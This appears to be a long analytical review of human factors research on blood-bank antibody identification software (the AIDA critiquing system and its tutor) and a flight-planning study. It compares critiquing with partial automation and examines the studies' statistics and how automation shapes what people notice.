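Guerlain and colleagues called the study a pilot, meant to guide later work. Researchers often look at several outcomes in a pilot without choosing a main one in advance. If they compare two equally good designs on four cases, the chance of finding at least one significant difference at the 5 per cent level can be as high as 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. A false positive is less of a worry here than in many pilots, because the difference appeared where the argument for critiquing gives reason to expect one, on cases outside the system's competence.

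If Irandoust is right, though, the experiment included only one case that the rules didn't fit. Recruiting more technologists would have given a more precise estimate for that case, but it would not have shown what happens on other such cases.

If a technologist accepts the computer's rule-outs, a rule that is too permissive can lead to a missed antibody, while one that is too strict leads only to a few unnecessary tests. Partial automation could therefore do badly with overly permissive rules but well with overly strict ones. Irandoust takes the study to suggest that a critiquing system is "safer" than other automated systems when knowledge is incomplete, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one case.

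What makes the case hard also matters. The tutor included what Miller and colleagues call "garden-path" cases, in which practising technologists had reached very implausible answers. Such cases test whether a computer can correct a person's mistakes. To test whether a person can correct the computer's mistakes, the experimenters need a case that the program gets wrong but a careful technologist can solve. If nearly everyone gets the case wrong, both groups fail and the design appears not to matter.

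Deliberately choosing a case where the program's rules fail is good experimental practice. With only typical patients, the researchers might have needed hundreds of cases to see one failure. But the result does not show how many errors a hospital would make with either design, because that depends on how common such cases are.

Suppose that a fraction f of a laboratory's cases lie outside the program's competence, and that partial automation adds 31 points to the misdiagnosis rate on those. To come out even on the total number of wrong answers, it would have to lower the rate on all other cases by

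31 × f / (1 − f)

percentage points compared with critiquing. If one case in 50 is outside the program's competence, this comes to about 0.6 points, or one fewer wrong answer in roughly 160 ordinary cases. If one case in five is, it comes to nearly 8 points. No study of 32 people could detect an improvement of 0.6 points, so a laboratory with a good program could not tell from the pilot which design would give it fewer errors overall. It might still prefer critiquing, if the errors on unusual cases were the ones most likely to harm a patient.

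### The missing comparison

The abstract mentions two designs but no group that worked without the computer's help. If there was no such group, the 29 per cent is a difference between two kinds of assistance and doesn't show whether either was better than no assistance.

Eight technologists gave wrong answers with partial automation, and three did with critiquing. The effect of each design depends on how many of 16 unaided technologists would have been wrong. If three would have been, partial automation caused five additional errors and the critic made no difference on that case. If eight would have been, partial automation did no harm and the critic prevented five errors. If ten would have been, both designs helped, and the critic helped more. A blood bank choosing between the two designs would prefer the critic in all three situations, but one deciding whether to buy any software would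 need to know how many errors technologists make without it.

The 1995 abstract's phrase "induced new errors" is a stronger claim than the comparison alone, because it means that people made mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. There is a reasonable argument for this claim even without an unaided group. A critic gives no warning of a mistake that its own rules contain, so on that case the critiquing group worked more or less alone and can stand in for an unaided group.

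The critiquing group is an imperfect substitute for people with no computer. The critic's silence or a mistaken warning could mislead the group and make it perform worse. The critic might also have other checks that still work on the case, which would help the group perform better. The substitution fails completely on the ordinary cases, because the critic is supposed to catch errors in them. The later study of 37 practitioners had the kind of comparison group that the pilot seems to have lacked.

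### Who starts the exchange

The two designs differed in whether the person or the computer judged first, and in whether the computer acted without being asked. The critic responded automatically as technologists worked, while the automated functions ran only on request. Either difference could have affected the number of errors.

Irandoust distinguishes active critics, which monitor the user continuously, from passive ones, which wait for a request. In one study, designers often called on a passive critic only after they had put so much work into a poor solution that repairing it was impractical. A blood-bank critic that technologists had to call on might similarly have missed many errors. The pilot therefore supports at most the use of critics that comment during the analysis, as its own did, and a laboratory could not assume that a "check my work" button would do as well.

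The automating group's result is also harder to interpret because technologists had to request the function, and some may have preferred to do their own rule-outs on the difficult case. Suppose that four of the 16 never asked for help and that all five extra errors came from the other 12. The excess among people who used the function would then be 42 percentage points instead of 31. But comparing only those 12 with the critiquing group would be unfair, because the people who asked for help may have been the ones who found the case hardest. Comparing the whole groups is safer, and it measures the effect of making the function available, which is what a laboratory has to decide whether to do.

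### An afternoon with unfamiliar software

A pilot like this gives people little time to get used to a program. Students usually took 5 to 20 minutes to solve a case on the tutor. At that pace, four cases would have taken a technologist 20 to 80 minutes, whereas hospital staff would use the software for years.

Longer use could shrink or widen the difference between partial automation and critiquing. Technologists who had seen the program make a wrong rule-out might start doing that step themselves whenever the reactions looked weak, which would make partial automation safer. But if the program's rule-outs were right for months, they might stop looking at the cells. The critic could also become less effective with use, since a technologist who had dismissed a dozen mistaken warnings might dismiss a correct one.

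## How the critiquing system AIDA worked

The pilot had favoured critiquing, so the group built AIDA as a critiquing system, with a wider range of checks and two safeguards for cases its rules did not fit. Like the tutor, AIDA followed a person's reasoning through the marks they made on an on-screen worksheet. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA), an example of a cooperative computer support*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) found that technologists who had AIDA's critiques misdiagnosed fewer cases than those who had no decision support.

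### A worksheet the program can read

The technologist begins by choosing a test from a menu. In the student version that Miller and colleagues describe, the menu covered the patient's history, the blood type, the screening cells, panels run under several conditions, and typing of the patient's own cells. As in a real laboratory, the technologist has to decide which results to look at, so the program can use each request as a clue to their plan.

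The results appear in a grid much like a paper worksheet, with a row for each test cell and a column for each antigen. The technologist can highlight a row to keep track of the cell they are reading, and can mark an antibody as ruled out, unlikely or likely. Each mark has its own colour and carries over from one display to the next, so if the technologist rules out anti-Jkb on the screening cells, that mark is still there when the panel appears.

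A technologist working on paper with several sheets has to copy earlier conclusions onto each one or remember them. One student who used the tutoring version was pleased not to have to write down "could be Jkb". Sixteen of the 41 errors in the 1991 study were clerical errors or slips, and a display that carries marks over might prevent some of them even without critiques. But wrong marks also carry over, and they look the same as correct ones on the next display.

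The program compares each mark with the conclusion that the rules in its expert model produce from the same results. The group based these rules on studies of how experts solve cases, what students misunderstand and how human tutors teach the task one to one. Miller and colleagues found that textbooks on antibody identification did not document many parts of such models. The rules could therefore include working knowledge that a student would not find in a book, but they also depended on which experts the group studied and which cases those experts worked through.

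### The anti-E example

In the group's published example of a critique, a technologist wrongly rules out anti-E and AIDA interrupts.

A technologist can make that mistake by relying on a single-dose cell. Suppose a cell carrying both E and e has not reacted. The technologist highlights its row, sees a 0 in every phase, and marks anti-E as ruled out. The program checks the cell's antigens against its own rule for E, which requires a cell with E and no e. The highlighted cell doesn't meet that condition, so the program displays a message while the row is still on the screen.

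For example, the tutor's message about anti-s, the error described with the pilot, identified the cell the student had used and explained that because it carried both forms of the antigen, it might not react even when the antibody was present. The program checked the evidence for a conclusion as well as the conclusion. This matters because a technologist can correctly rule out an antibody using the wrong cell, and will probably repeat the mistake on a patient for whom it makes a difference.

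The technologist then decides what to do. As one student said of the tutor, "You don't have to do what it tells you." In the example, the sensible response is to remove the mark and look for a cell with a double dose of E.

Without the warning, the mistake would have led the technologist to stop considering anti-E when choosing further cells, and the coloured mark would have appeared on every later panel as a reminder that anti-E was settled.

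### Five kinds of error

AIDA monitored the technologist for five kinds of error. Some of these checks relied on the program's rule-out rules, so they were less useful when those rules were wrong.

**Errors of commission** are conclusions the technologist draws that the evidence doesn't support, as in the anti-E example. The check works equally well for slips and misunderstandings, since both leave the same mark on the screen. It doesn't help when the program's own rule is too permissive, as with the rule about anti-e.

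An **error of omission** occurs when the technologist fails to draw a conclusion that the evidence supports. In the invented panel from the first section, cell 4 carries both Fya and S and did not react. A technologist who uses it to rule out anti-Fya and then moves on without ruling out anti-S has made this error. It is harder to time a critique of an omission than of a wrong mark, because a technologist who has not yet ruled out anti-S may be about to do so. The program has to wait for a sign that they have finished, such as a request for another test.

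This is the check that can do harm when the rules are wrong, because it would prompt a technologist to cross off a weak anti-e they had deliberately left on the list.

In an **incomplete protocol**, the technologist stops too soon, even if every mark is correct. For example, they report anti-E without typing the patient's own cells for E, or before they have three reacting cells with E and three non-reacting cells without it. The program can detect this without knowing whether anti-E is the right answer.

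An answer can be inconsistent with the data because it leaves a reaction unexplained, as anti-K would for cell 1 of the invented panel. It can also predict reactions that did not occur. Anti-E with anti-Fya would account for every positive reaction, but cells 4 and 6 carry Fya and did not react.

Checking for unexplained positive reactions requires only the antigen table and the test results, so it can expose a faulty rule-out. Suppose a weak anti-e reacts with three of four suitable cells, and the technologist rules it out because of the fourth, as the program's rule allows. An answer without anti-e may not explain the three reactions. The check misses the error when a second, stronger antibody reacts with the same cells, because that antibody already explains the reactions. The check for unexplained negative reactions has the opposite weakness. A simple version would flag the correct answer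 here, because anti-e leaves the fourth cell's 0 unexplained.

An answer is **inconsistent with prior probability** if it fits the results but rarely occurs in patients. Miller and colleagues give the example of anti-C alone in an Rh-negative patient, one who lacks D. Most red cells that carry C also carry D, so an Rh-negative patient who has been exposed to C has usually been exposed to D and tends to make anti-D as well.

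The reasoning follows Bayes' rule, which in its simplest form is

odds after the tests = odds before the tests × how much better the results fit one answer than the other

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in Rh-negative patients anti-C with anti-D is 20 times as common as anti-C alone, and that the results are four times as probable if the patient has anti-C alone as if the patient has both. The odds in favour of anti-C alone are then 1/20 × 4, or 1 to 5, so it is still the less likely answer even though it fits the results better.

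The tutor also checked how probable the results would be if the answer were true. Anti-K, for instance, is unlikely to produce strong reactions only at immediate spin, since it usually shows up in the antiglobulin phase. One expert called both sorts of implausible answer "unicorns", and her advice to a student who reached one by normal methods was to go back and check more closely. This is good advice for a program to give too, because a few patients do have the rare antibody.

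Both plausibility checks work independently of the rule-outs. But missing a second antibody usually makes an answer look more plausible, because most patients with any alloantibody have only one. A technologist who reported "anti-E" and missed an anti-K would therefore be unlikely to trigger a warning from these checks. Anti-C alone is an exception, because anti-C usually occurs with another antibody.

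### A warning about weak reactions

The designers knew that AIDA's rules were least reliable when reactions were weak, so they gave it metaknowledge, which is a set of rules for detecting cases where a system's own knowledge may be unreliable. These rules produced a warning when the reactions were weak.

Recognizing weak reactions requires much less knowledge than solving the case. The program only has to read the grades on the screen, where a panel full of 1+ reactions looks quite different from one of 3+ and 4+. It does not have to work out which antibody is weak or whether a given 0 is misleading. Once warned, the technologist can treat each rule-out as tentative or repeat the test with a more sensitive method.

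The warning should work for a weak anti-e on its own, because the cells that did react would react weakly enough to trigger it. If a strong antibody also reacts with the same cells, they show 3+ instead of 1+ and do not trigger the warning. A weak antibody that does not react at all also fails to trigger it.

Metaknowledge can be brittle too, because designers can write warnings only about problems someone has thought of. The designers could write one about weak reactions because they already knew about that problem.

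The warning could also conflict with the check for omissions. On a panel with weak reactions, one rule triggers a warning to be careful about ruling out antibodies, while another triggers a message that anti-e has not been ruled out. A technologist who receives both messages has to decide which to believe, and the more specific one may well be more persuasive.

### Converging evidence before the final answer

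The second safeguard came from watching an expert, who looked for other kinds of evidence besides rule-outs before accepting an answer. The designers had AIDA check for this converging evidence before the final answer. The student version checked for antigen typing and the three-and-three standard, and treated the protocol as incomplete if these steps were missing.

Antigen typing is valuable because it is almost independent of the panel. The panel tests the patient's serum against other people's cells, whereas typing tests the patient's cells with a manufactured reagent. A weak antibody in the serum can invalidate every rule-out on the panel without affecting the typing. So if a faulty rule leads the technologist to the wrong antibody, typing may expose the error.

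The chance that typing the patient's cells will expose a wrong answer depends on how common the antigen is. Suppose the technologist wrongly reports anti-K. Typing would contradict that report if the patient's cells carried K, but roughly nine in ten people of European descent lack K, so for most patients the result would appear to support the wrong answer. Nearly everyone has the e antigen, so typing would expose almost every false report of anti-e.

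Typing is less useful for catching an antibody that the technologist has missed. If the technologist's answer is anti-E, the protocol calls for typing the patient for E, which doesn't show whether the patient also has anti-K. The three-and-three standard has the same gap, as the invented panel showed. Typing for every common antigen still in doubt, or testing another cell chosen to separate the two antibodies, would protect the technologist better.

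### Why AIDA interrupted in the middle of a case

AIDA commented while users were still working on a case. A system that waited for the final answer would have been simpler to build and less annoying to use, but Miller and colleagues argue that help has much more impact while a student is still looking at the relevant results than in a summary at the end of the case. The tutor's arrows also spared students from reading explanations of what they already knew.

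In the 1991 error study, the technologists reached the right final answer every time, so a program that checked only final answers would have missed all 41 errors.

Comments on each step also show the technologist where the reasoning went wrong. A technologist told only that "anti-K" is wrong has to search the whole worksheet for the mistake.

AIDA's designers wanted to avoid extra data entry. A critiquing system needs a record of what the user has concluded, but a technologist with a patient waiting has little reason to type explanations for a computer. AIDA therefore relied on marks that technologists already had reasons to make, since on paper they would cross off the same antibodies with a pencil.

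The program also needed the test results, which the tutor's cases had stored in advance. Miller and colleagues estimate that a teacher took an hour and a half to three hours to create and enter a new case. A hospital would have fewer results to enter for each patient, since it would enter only the tests it had run, but someone would still have to type in the reactions or connect the program to the instruments.

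A program that comments frequently also has to follow the order in which people work. Otherwise, a technologist who likes to form a hypothesis first and complete the rule-outs later might receive warnings about steps they already planned to take.

### The Transfusion Medicine Tutor

The group also developed the software for teaching. *Empirical evaluation of the transfusion medicine tutor* describes the tutor as a modification of AIDA, but a working tutor existed by 1993, two years before Guerlain and colleagues published their comparison, so the group probably developed the two programs side by side. The NIH, the US government's medical research agency, funded the tutor from December 1993 to November 1996. The plan was to refine the tutor, run pilot tests, and then hold a large trial in classrooms.

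In the first trials, students received complete cases to solve, and many seemed overwhelmed, even though they had already covered the material in their courses. The group concluded that a program that only reacts to errors may not be the best way to teach students who make so many. It added five lessons, the first four on parts of the task, and a paper checklist of the steps the program expected.

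The group then tested the revised tutor on 30 medical technology students at another university, whose staff had not helped to develop it. The researchers randomly assigned half the students to the tutored group, which got immediate feedback from the computer, used the checklist and could ask an instructor for help. The control group worked through the same lessons with the tutoring functions off. After each case, they still saw a summary that compared their answer with the correct one and described how an expert would have solved the case.

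Before the lessons, each student attempted a case in which two antibodies together produced a pattern that looked like that of a different, single antibody, and 29 of the 30 got it wrong. After the lessons, they attempted a matching case with the computer's feedback switched off for everyone. The number of correct answers rose from none to 13 among the 15 tutored students, and from one to four among the 15 controls. On a further case, in which one antibody masked another, 14 of the tutored students and four of the controls were right.

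The program gave no warnings during the tests, so these results show what students had learned, but not how much of that learning came from the computer. The tutored students had three advantages over the controls, and they were allowed to keep one of them, the checklist, during the final cases. Some may have succeeded because they had the steps in front of them on paper.

The instructor, at least, seems not to have been essential. *The Transfusion Medicine Tutor* (Obradovich, 1996) reports a second study in which 36 students used the full tutoring functions without an instructor and went from 19 per cent correct to between 83 and 86 per cent.

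The computer's logs from the first study also recorded which errors the students made on the two matching cases. The table shows how many of the 15 students in each group made each error at least once.

| Error | Tutored, before | Tutored, after | Control, before | Control, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly ruled out a correct antibody | 7 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Failed to rule out an antibody when appropriate | 13 | 5 | 13 | 11 |
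| Did not type the patient's cells | 9 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Did not meet the three-and-three standard | 7 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Left positive reactions unexplained | 14 | 2 | 11 | 8 |
| Left negative reactions unexplained | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The tutored students became much better at collecting converging evidence and checking that their answer explained the positive reactions. These habits remain useful when a rule for ruling out antibodies is wrong. Fewer of them ruled out a correct antibody, but after the lessons the groups differed by only two students on that error, which could easily be chance. Students could also learn the program's mistakes. If the tutor taught a student a fallible rule about anti-e, the student would go on applying it in a laboratory without the tutor.

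The students could not judge how much the tutoring had helped them. All 30 said they would recommend the program to others. Nine of the 15 control students strongly agreed they had learned a great deal from it, compared with six of the tutored students.

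## The hospital experiment: the same software with and without critiques

After students had learned from the tutoring version, the group tested AIDA on 37 practitioners at seven hospitals to see how it affected staff who could already do the job. Some used the program with its critiques on, and others with them off. On the three test cases within the system's competence, nobody who had the critiques gave a wrong final answer. On the fourth case, which was outside its competence, people with the critiques did better than people without them, but some people with the critiques still got it wrong.

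Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) presented the comparison in a conference paper, *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, and the journal *Human Factors* published the full study in 1999. The conference abstract describes the comparison as one of the few evaluations of critiquing in which practitioners solved real-world tasks.

### What the comparison group had

According to the 1995 abstract, the control group had "no decision support". The group got no advice, but AIDA with its critiques off still provides the on-screen worksheet, with coloured marks that carry over from one panel to the next. The experiment therefore measures what critiques add to a good display. A hospital that replaced paper worksheets with AIDA would also get the display, so it might gain more than the experiment suggests.

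The abstract describes no difference between the two groups other than the critiques. But if the researchers also trained the groups differently, for example by giving the group with critiques an instructor's help, as the tutored students had in the first trial that Obradovich reports, the critiques might not account for the whole improvement.

Even if both groups had received identical instruction, the critiques would have taught one group more during the four posttest cases, which people solved after a pretest and training. A technologist whom AIDA had corrected for relying on a single-dose cell might avoid that mistake on the next case without any warning. Irandoust cites the critiquing researcher Silverman, who held that the purpose of critiquing is to remind experts of skills they neglected to apply, and that any learning is a by-product. The misdiagnosis rates reflect both the reminders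 and the learning. A hospital that planned to leave the critiques on every day would want this combined figure. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a final case with the critiques off for everyone, as in the student trial.

The participants came from seven hospitals, about five from each on average. Colleagues share training and habits, so five people from one laboratory provide less information than five from different laboratories. Differences between laboratories would largely cancel out if the researchers divided the participants within each hospital. But if they assigned whole hospitals to one group or the other, a single laboratory with a good local rule about weak reactions could have shifted a group's result by several people.

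### Three cases without a wrong answer

Accounts of the study give the reduction in misdiagnosis as 30 to 60 per cent or as 31 to 63 per cent. These figures must be percentage points, because the group with critiques made no misdiagnoses on these three cases, which would be a relative reduction of 100 per cent. The reduction therefore equals the other group's error rate, so roughly 30 to 60 per cent of the practitioners who worked without critiques gave a wrong final answer on these cases.

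That rate is surprisingly high for working staff, since no technologist named a wrong antibody in the 1991 study of routine work. The test cases must have been much harder than a normal day's work. A laboratory whose staff already get nearly every case right cannot lower its misdiagnosis rate by 30 points.

A result of zero has a margin of error as well. Suppose that 18 people had the critiques and that each had a 15 per cent chance of getting a particular case wrong. The probability that all 18 would get it right is

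0.85¹⁸ ≈ 0.05

so one perfect case doesn't exclude a substantial error rate. Three perfect cases are better evidence. With 54 answers and no mistakes, an average error rate much above 5 per cent would be surprising, at least if the answers were independent of one another.

Critiquing probably worked so well because the task suits it. Irandoust lists Perry Miller's conditions for a critic that simply reacts to mistakes: designers can write a specific rule for each type of wrong answer, the standards for judging a solution are few and objective, there are only one or two correct outcomes, and the critic can judge each subtask separately. Antibody identification mostly meets these conditions, but its subtasks are not fully separate because one antibody can mask another. AIDA's checks on the whole answer partly made up for this.

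The participants' experience may also have helped. According to work that Irandoust cites, critiquing systems are most useful to competent or proficient people on partly structured tasks, and to people of intermediate skill on well-structured ones. A practitioner who already knows why a single-dose cell is weak evidence needs only a short message, but a student may need the whole explanation.

Misdiagnosis rates don't measure how much the critiques interrupt and slow down the work. A program that interrupted after every mark might prevent every wrong answer, but a busy laboratory would soon switch it off. Irandoust quotes a source that describes keeping such systems "quiet most of the time" as a major challenge for their designers. To judge this aspect of AIDA, a hospital would need to know how often AIDA interrupted people who were right and how much longer they took to finish a case.

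### The case outside the system's competence

On the remaining case, the reported reduction was 31 per cent. If half the control group got it wrong, a relative reduction of 31 per cent would mean that about 35 per cent of the people with critiques got it wrong. A reduction of 31 percentage points would mean that 19 per cent did.

Percentage points are the more likely meaning. The reported range of 31 to 63 must be in points at its upper end, and its lower end may well be this case. Simple head counts support the same reading. Thirty-seven people divide most evenly into groups of 19 and 18. If 19 worked without critiques, 12 wrong answers would be 63 per cent, the top of the range, while no number of people out of 18 comes to 63 per cent. With 19 people in the control group and 18 in the other, only three pairs of results give a difference that rounds to 31 points:

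| Wrong without critiques (of 19) | Wrong with critiques (of 18) | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (37%) | 1 (6%) | 0.04 |
| 8 (42%) | 2 (11%) | 0.06 |
| 9 (47%) | 3 (17%) | 0.08 |

No pair of results in groups of these sizes gives a relative reduction that rounds to 31 per cent. The group sizes are assumed, so this is supporting evidence, not proof.

The p-values come from Fisher's exact test, the method used earlier for the pilot. They are consistent with the 1995 abstract, in which Guerlain and colleagues call the improvement on this case a "trend", a word researchers usually use for a difference that falls short of statistical significance. A difference of eight wrong answers against two would fall short, as would nine against three.

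The finding that critiques help even where the program's rules are inadequate is the most interesting one for anyone worried about brittleness, but it is also the least certain. Each of the three pairs is compatible with a true benefit of anywhere from a few points to more than 50.

A later handbook chapter is inconsistent about which case this was, listing Posttest Case 2 as within the system's competence in one place and outside it in another. This is probably a slip, but the classification matters because if researchers classified a case as outside the system's competence after people with critiques had got it wrong, and for that reason, the claim that critiques eliminated errors on all the other cases would be true by definition. If the fourth case involved weak reactions, for which AIDA already had a warning, its designers had good reason to classify it that way before seeing any results.

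### One p-value for four cases

The 1995 abstract gives a p-value below 0.000005 for the difference in misdiagnosis across all four cases. Other accounts of the study give p-values below 0.000003 and below 0.01. These figures are compatible, since a value below 0.000003 is also below the other two thresholds. They may come from different tests or different ways of grouping the cases.

A very small combined p-value for four cases is almost no evidence about any one of them. Suppose that, of the 19 people without critiques, six got the first case within the system's competence wrong, eight the second and 12 the third, while nobody with critiques got any of the three wrong. Those rates are close to the reported range. Suppose also that the critiques made no difference on the one case outside the system's competence. Fisher's method for combining p-values, a different procedure from the exact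 test, would still give a combined figure of about 0.0000035 for the four cases.

The pooled result could therefore look as strong as the published one even if the critiques had not helped at all on the fourth case. The calculation treats the cases as independent, but they were not, because the same people solved all four. Still, in any pooled test, large differences in three cases can produce a strong overall result even if the fourth shows no difference.

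### Following the critic and judging it

When a critic is always right, a technologist who thinks about each message and one who simply obeys will reach the same answer. The zero error rate on the three competent cases could therefore reflect either careful judgement or blind compliance. Irandoust mentions a related risk. Critics that compare the user's solution to their own may lead users to make their work more like the program's, which can promote overconfidence.

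On the fourth case, following a mistaken prompt to rule out an antibody could turn a correct answer into a wrong one. According to the abstract, people who do the task themselves have "a basis for judging the computer's reasoning". The lower error rate on this case fits that claim, but the rate would also be lower if the program's useful messages outnumbered its harmful ones.

The 31-point reduction is a net figure. Suppose that eight of the 18 people with critiques would have got the case wrong on their own, and that two did get it wrong. The critiques may have prevented six errors and caused none, or prevented all eight and caused two among people who would have been right without them. A blood bank would want to know which, because it could remove a misleading message from the program.

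Misdiagnosis rates cannot distinguish these possibilities, but a record of the marks and messages on each worksheet could. If a technologist marked the correct antibody as likely and ruled it out just after AIDA prompted for a rule-out, the critique probably caused the error. If the technologist ruled it out before any message appeared and AIDA did not flag the error, the software failed to detect the technologist's own mistake. A technologist might also see the warning about weak reactions and carry on anyway. Each case would count as one misdiagnosis, but the first requires a better rule, the second an additional check and the third a more persuasive warning.

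AIDA's two safeguards, the warning about weak reactions and the checks for converging evidence, may explain much of the improvement on the fourth case. If so, a laboratory could not expect the same improvement from a critiquing system without them. To find out, the researchers would have needed another group of participants to use AIDA with the safeguards removed.

Some evidence from elsewhere suggests that criticism can be useful when the critic has incomplete information. Irandoust describes a simulation by Kuilboer and colleagues in which human reviewers commented on general practitioners' decisions during 87 patient visits. The reviewers asked for more information 90 times. After the doctors had answered 64 per cent of these requests, the reviewers left 74 per cent of their comments unchanged. But the reviewers knew what information they lacked. A program with a bad rule may have all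 the test results it needs and still produce the wrong conclusion, and more data of the same kind will not necessarily help.

### No group used partial automation

The hospital experiment tested a critic against no advice at all, rather than against partial automation as Guerlain and colleagues had done in the pilot.

| | Pilot | Hospital experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 32 certified technologists | 37 practitioners at seven hospitals |
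| Alternative to critiquing | Partial automation | The same software without critiques |
| Reported difference | 29 per cent more errors with partial automation | No errors with critiques on three cases, and 31 per cent fewer on the fourth |

The 1995 abstract contrasts the trend on the fourth case with the "usual problems" of people who cannot recover from the faulty reasoning of a brittle, partially automated system. That contrast relies on evidence from outside the experiment. Irandoust suggests that a critic is safer because the user remains in charge and vigilant. But everyone in the hospital study did their own analysis, with or without critiques, so the experiment could not show whether handing over part of the analysis would have made them less vigilant.

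The experiment also could not show that the safeguards worked only because AIDA was a critic. A program that fills in rule-outs on request could also warn about weak reactions, or check for antigen typing before the technologist reports an answer, and it might have produced some of the same improvement.

The two studies are easy to confuse because their percentages are similar. The handbook chapter gives 31 per cent for the pilot, where other accounts give 29, and 31 per cent is also the hospital study's figure for the fourth case. Someone may have mixed up the two studies' figures, although with groups this small the match could be a coincidence.

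If both figures are percentage points and both apply to a case outside the system's competence, critiquing would be 31 points better than no advice and 29 points better than partial automation. Partial automation would then be about as good as no advice. That would be surprising, and it would count against the idea that partial automation leads people into errors they would otherwise have avoided.

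This subtraction can't settle the matter because it combines results from different people, possibly different cases, and two versions of the critic, with AIDA's having the wider range of checks. A direct answer would require one experiment with three groups working on the same cases: one with critiques, one with partial automation and one with neither.

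## Why the computer's role might change what people notice

The error rates from the two blood-bank experiments show how many people made mistakes, but not what they looked at or thought. If critiquing protects technologists from a computer's mistakes better than partial automation does, they should notice something when the computer critiques their work that they miss when it does part of the work for them. The Ohio State group looked for this difference in flight planning, where pilots thought aloud as they worked.

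### What being engaged looks like

Writers on automation often describe a person as engaged, or "in the loop", without explaining how anyone could tell. In a blood bank, an observer could check whether the technologist looks at the raw data (the reactions of individual cells), forms a conclusion before seeing the computer's, and can reject the computer's conclusion for a reason, such as that the other e-positive cells all reacted weakly.

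Technologists who rule out antibodies before seeing the computer's response do not necessarily examine the cells more closely than those who see its rule-outs first. One technologist may read the computer's rule-outs and then study every cell, while another may cross off a dozen antibodies in ten seconds, before any critique appears, and hardly look at a cell.

Critiquing guarantees only that people judge first, so using that order as evidence that critiquing keeps them engaged would be circular. The evidence has to come from the other two signs: whether people who judge first look more closely at the data and whether they find better reasons to disagree.

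### Three explanations

Suppose a patient has a weak anti-e, which reacts 1+ with three suitable cells and does not react with a fourth. The program crosses off anti-e because of the fourth cell, and the technologist accepts this. The technologist could come to accept it in at least three ways.

The simplest explanation is reduced effort, often called complacency. The technologist sees that the rule-outs are done and doesn't check them. If this is the cause, people with partial automation should open fewer results and spend less time on them, and those who do check should catch the mistake as often as anyone else. A bonus for accuracy, or a recent experience of the program being wrong, should also help people catch more mistakes.

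Alternatively, the technologist may look at all four cells but interpret them differently. With anti-e already crossed off, three 1+ reactions may look like noise, or like signs of some other antibody. If interpretation is biased in this way, people with and without the computer's conclusion will look at the same data and disagree about what it means. Hiding the conclusion until the technologist has written down their own should remove the effect.

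The last explanation is that technologists never think to use what they know. They know that a weak antibody can fail to react with some cells, and would say so if asked. But they usually think of this while comparing the e-positive cells one by one, and the computer has done that comparison for them. On this account, the harm depends on which subtask the computer takes over. Anything that made technologists compare those cells themselves should help, even after they had seen the computer's answer, but telling them to try harder might do very little.

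Smith's group stresses that people may interpret information in a biased way and fail to recall relevant knowledge. In their 1997 paper on brittleness, Smith and colleagues conclude that seeing a suggestion early in their own evaluation can affect both how people assess the situation and how they judge the alternatives.

### Thirty pilots and a flight-planning program

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested 30 airline pilots who had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The pilots had to change the route of a flight already in the air because of bad weather. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of the software:

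- Sketching only. The pilot drew a route by clicking on navigation points on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
- Suggestions on request. The pilot could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask for the shortest route within them.
- Automatic suggestion. The pilot had all of these tools, but the computer also displayed a route of its own as soon as it detected a problem, using limits of no turbulence and no precipitation.

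A session lasted three hours, about half of it training. Everyone then solved the same four cases in the same order.

The researchers chose the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered thunderstorms, because the program handled it badly. It treated the weather forecast as certain. It automatically suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that could grow and merge, although a western route was clearly better. Pilots who requested a route got the eastern one if they allowed no turbulence or precipitation, and the western one if they allowed a little of each.

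The table gives the results for this case, out of ten pilots in each group. "Compared directions" means the pilot had detailed routes in more than one general direction.

| Version | Chose the poor eastern route | Compared directions | Looked at radar | Looked at winds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 1 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Suggestions on request | 3 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Automatic suggestion | 4 | 9 | 10 | 5 |

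The pilots with the automatic suggestion seem to have made an effort. All ten checked the radar, and nine compared directions, more than in either of the other groups. That count may slightly overstate their effort, since the computer had already drawn one route and they needed only one more to make a comparison. Four of them still chose the eastern route.

Their reasoning fits biased interpretation better. Several produced a western route, saw that the forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight, and rejected it for that alone. They then returned to the computer's route by default and showed no sign of considering what would happen if the storms beside it moved. One of them said in the debriefing that he would actually prefer the western route.

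Layton and colleagues object to "overreliance" as an explanation. The word means accepting a computer's output, or its silence, without applying one's own knowledge, and they consider it too shallow to guide a designer. It describes the result but doesn't explain how a pilot who has looked at the radar and drawn an alternative route still ends up with the bad one.

Less effort is still a reasonable explanation for the group that requested suggestions, which is most like the technologists with partial automation. Only three of its pilots compared directions in the third case, and only one looked at the winds. If each pilot's work on each case is counted separately, the pilots who requested routes looked at the winds in 13 of 40 instances, compared with 25 for those who only sketched and 22 for those with automatic suggestions. Layton and colleagues found no clear difference between the groups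 in the data they viewed in the third case, though they noted a trend toward the requesting group viewing less. With ten pilots in a group, two or three incurious people could produce much of that trend.

### How drawing a route brought the forecast into doubt

The best evidence for untriggered knowledge comes from the first case, a flight from the Portland area to Northbrook with a line of thunderstorms in its path. All 30 pilots went north of the storms. Of the 20 who could get a route from the computer, 18 accepted the one it suggested. Only two of the ten who sketched their own routes chose that one, and six chose routes farther from the storms.

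The difference seems to have arisen because a pilot who sketches has to choose one leg at a time. At one navigation point north of the storms, the pilots had to decide whether to turn towards the destination or keep going east for a while, so they enlarged that part of the map. They could then see that the turn passed close to the forecast storm, and some began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One said, "Let's take a look at how much further north we could go".

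Most of the pilots who got a finished route looked at it on the national map, checked the time and fuel, and accepted it. Only five of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions displayed the network of air routes, which all ten pilots who sketched routes had to use. Pilots in every group must have known that storms don't always follow forecasts, but those who sketched had to make a decision where that mattered.

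The researchers had predicted in general terms that automatic suggestions would make pilots less likely to think about uncertainty, but they did not foresee the effect in this case. They said they had made the same oversight as the pilots by not adequately considering what uncertain weather would mean for someone drawing the route by hand.

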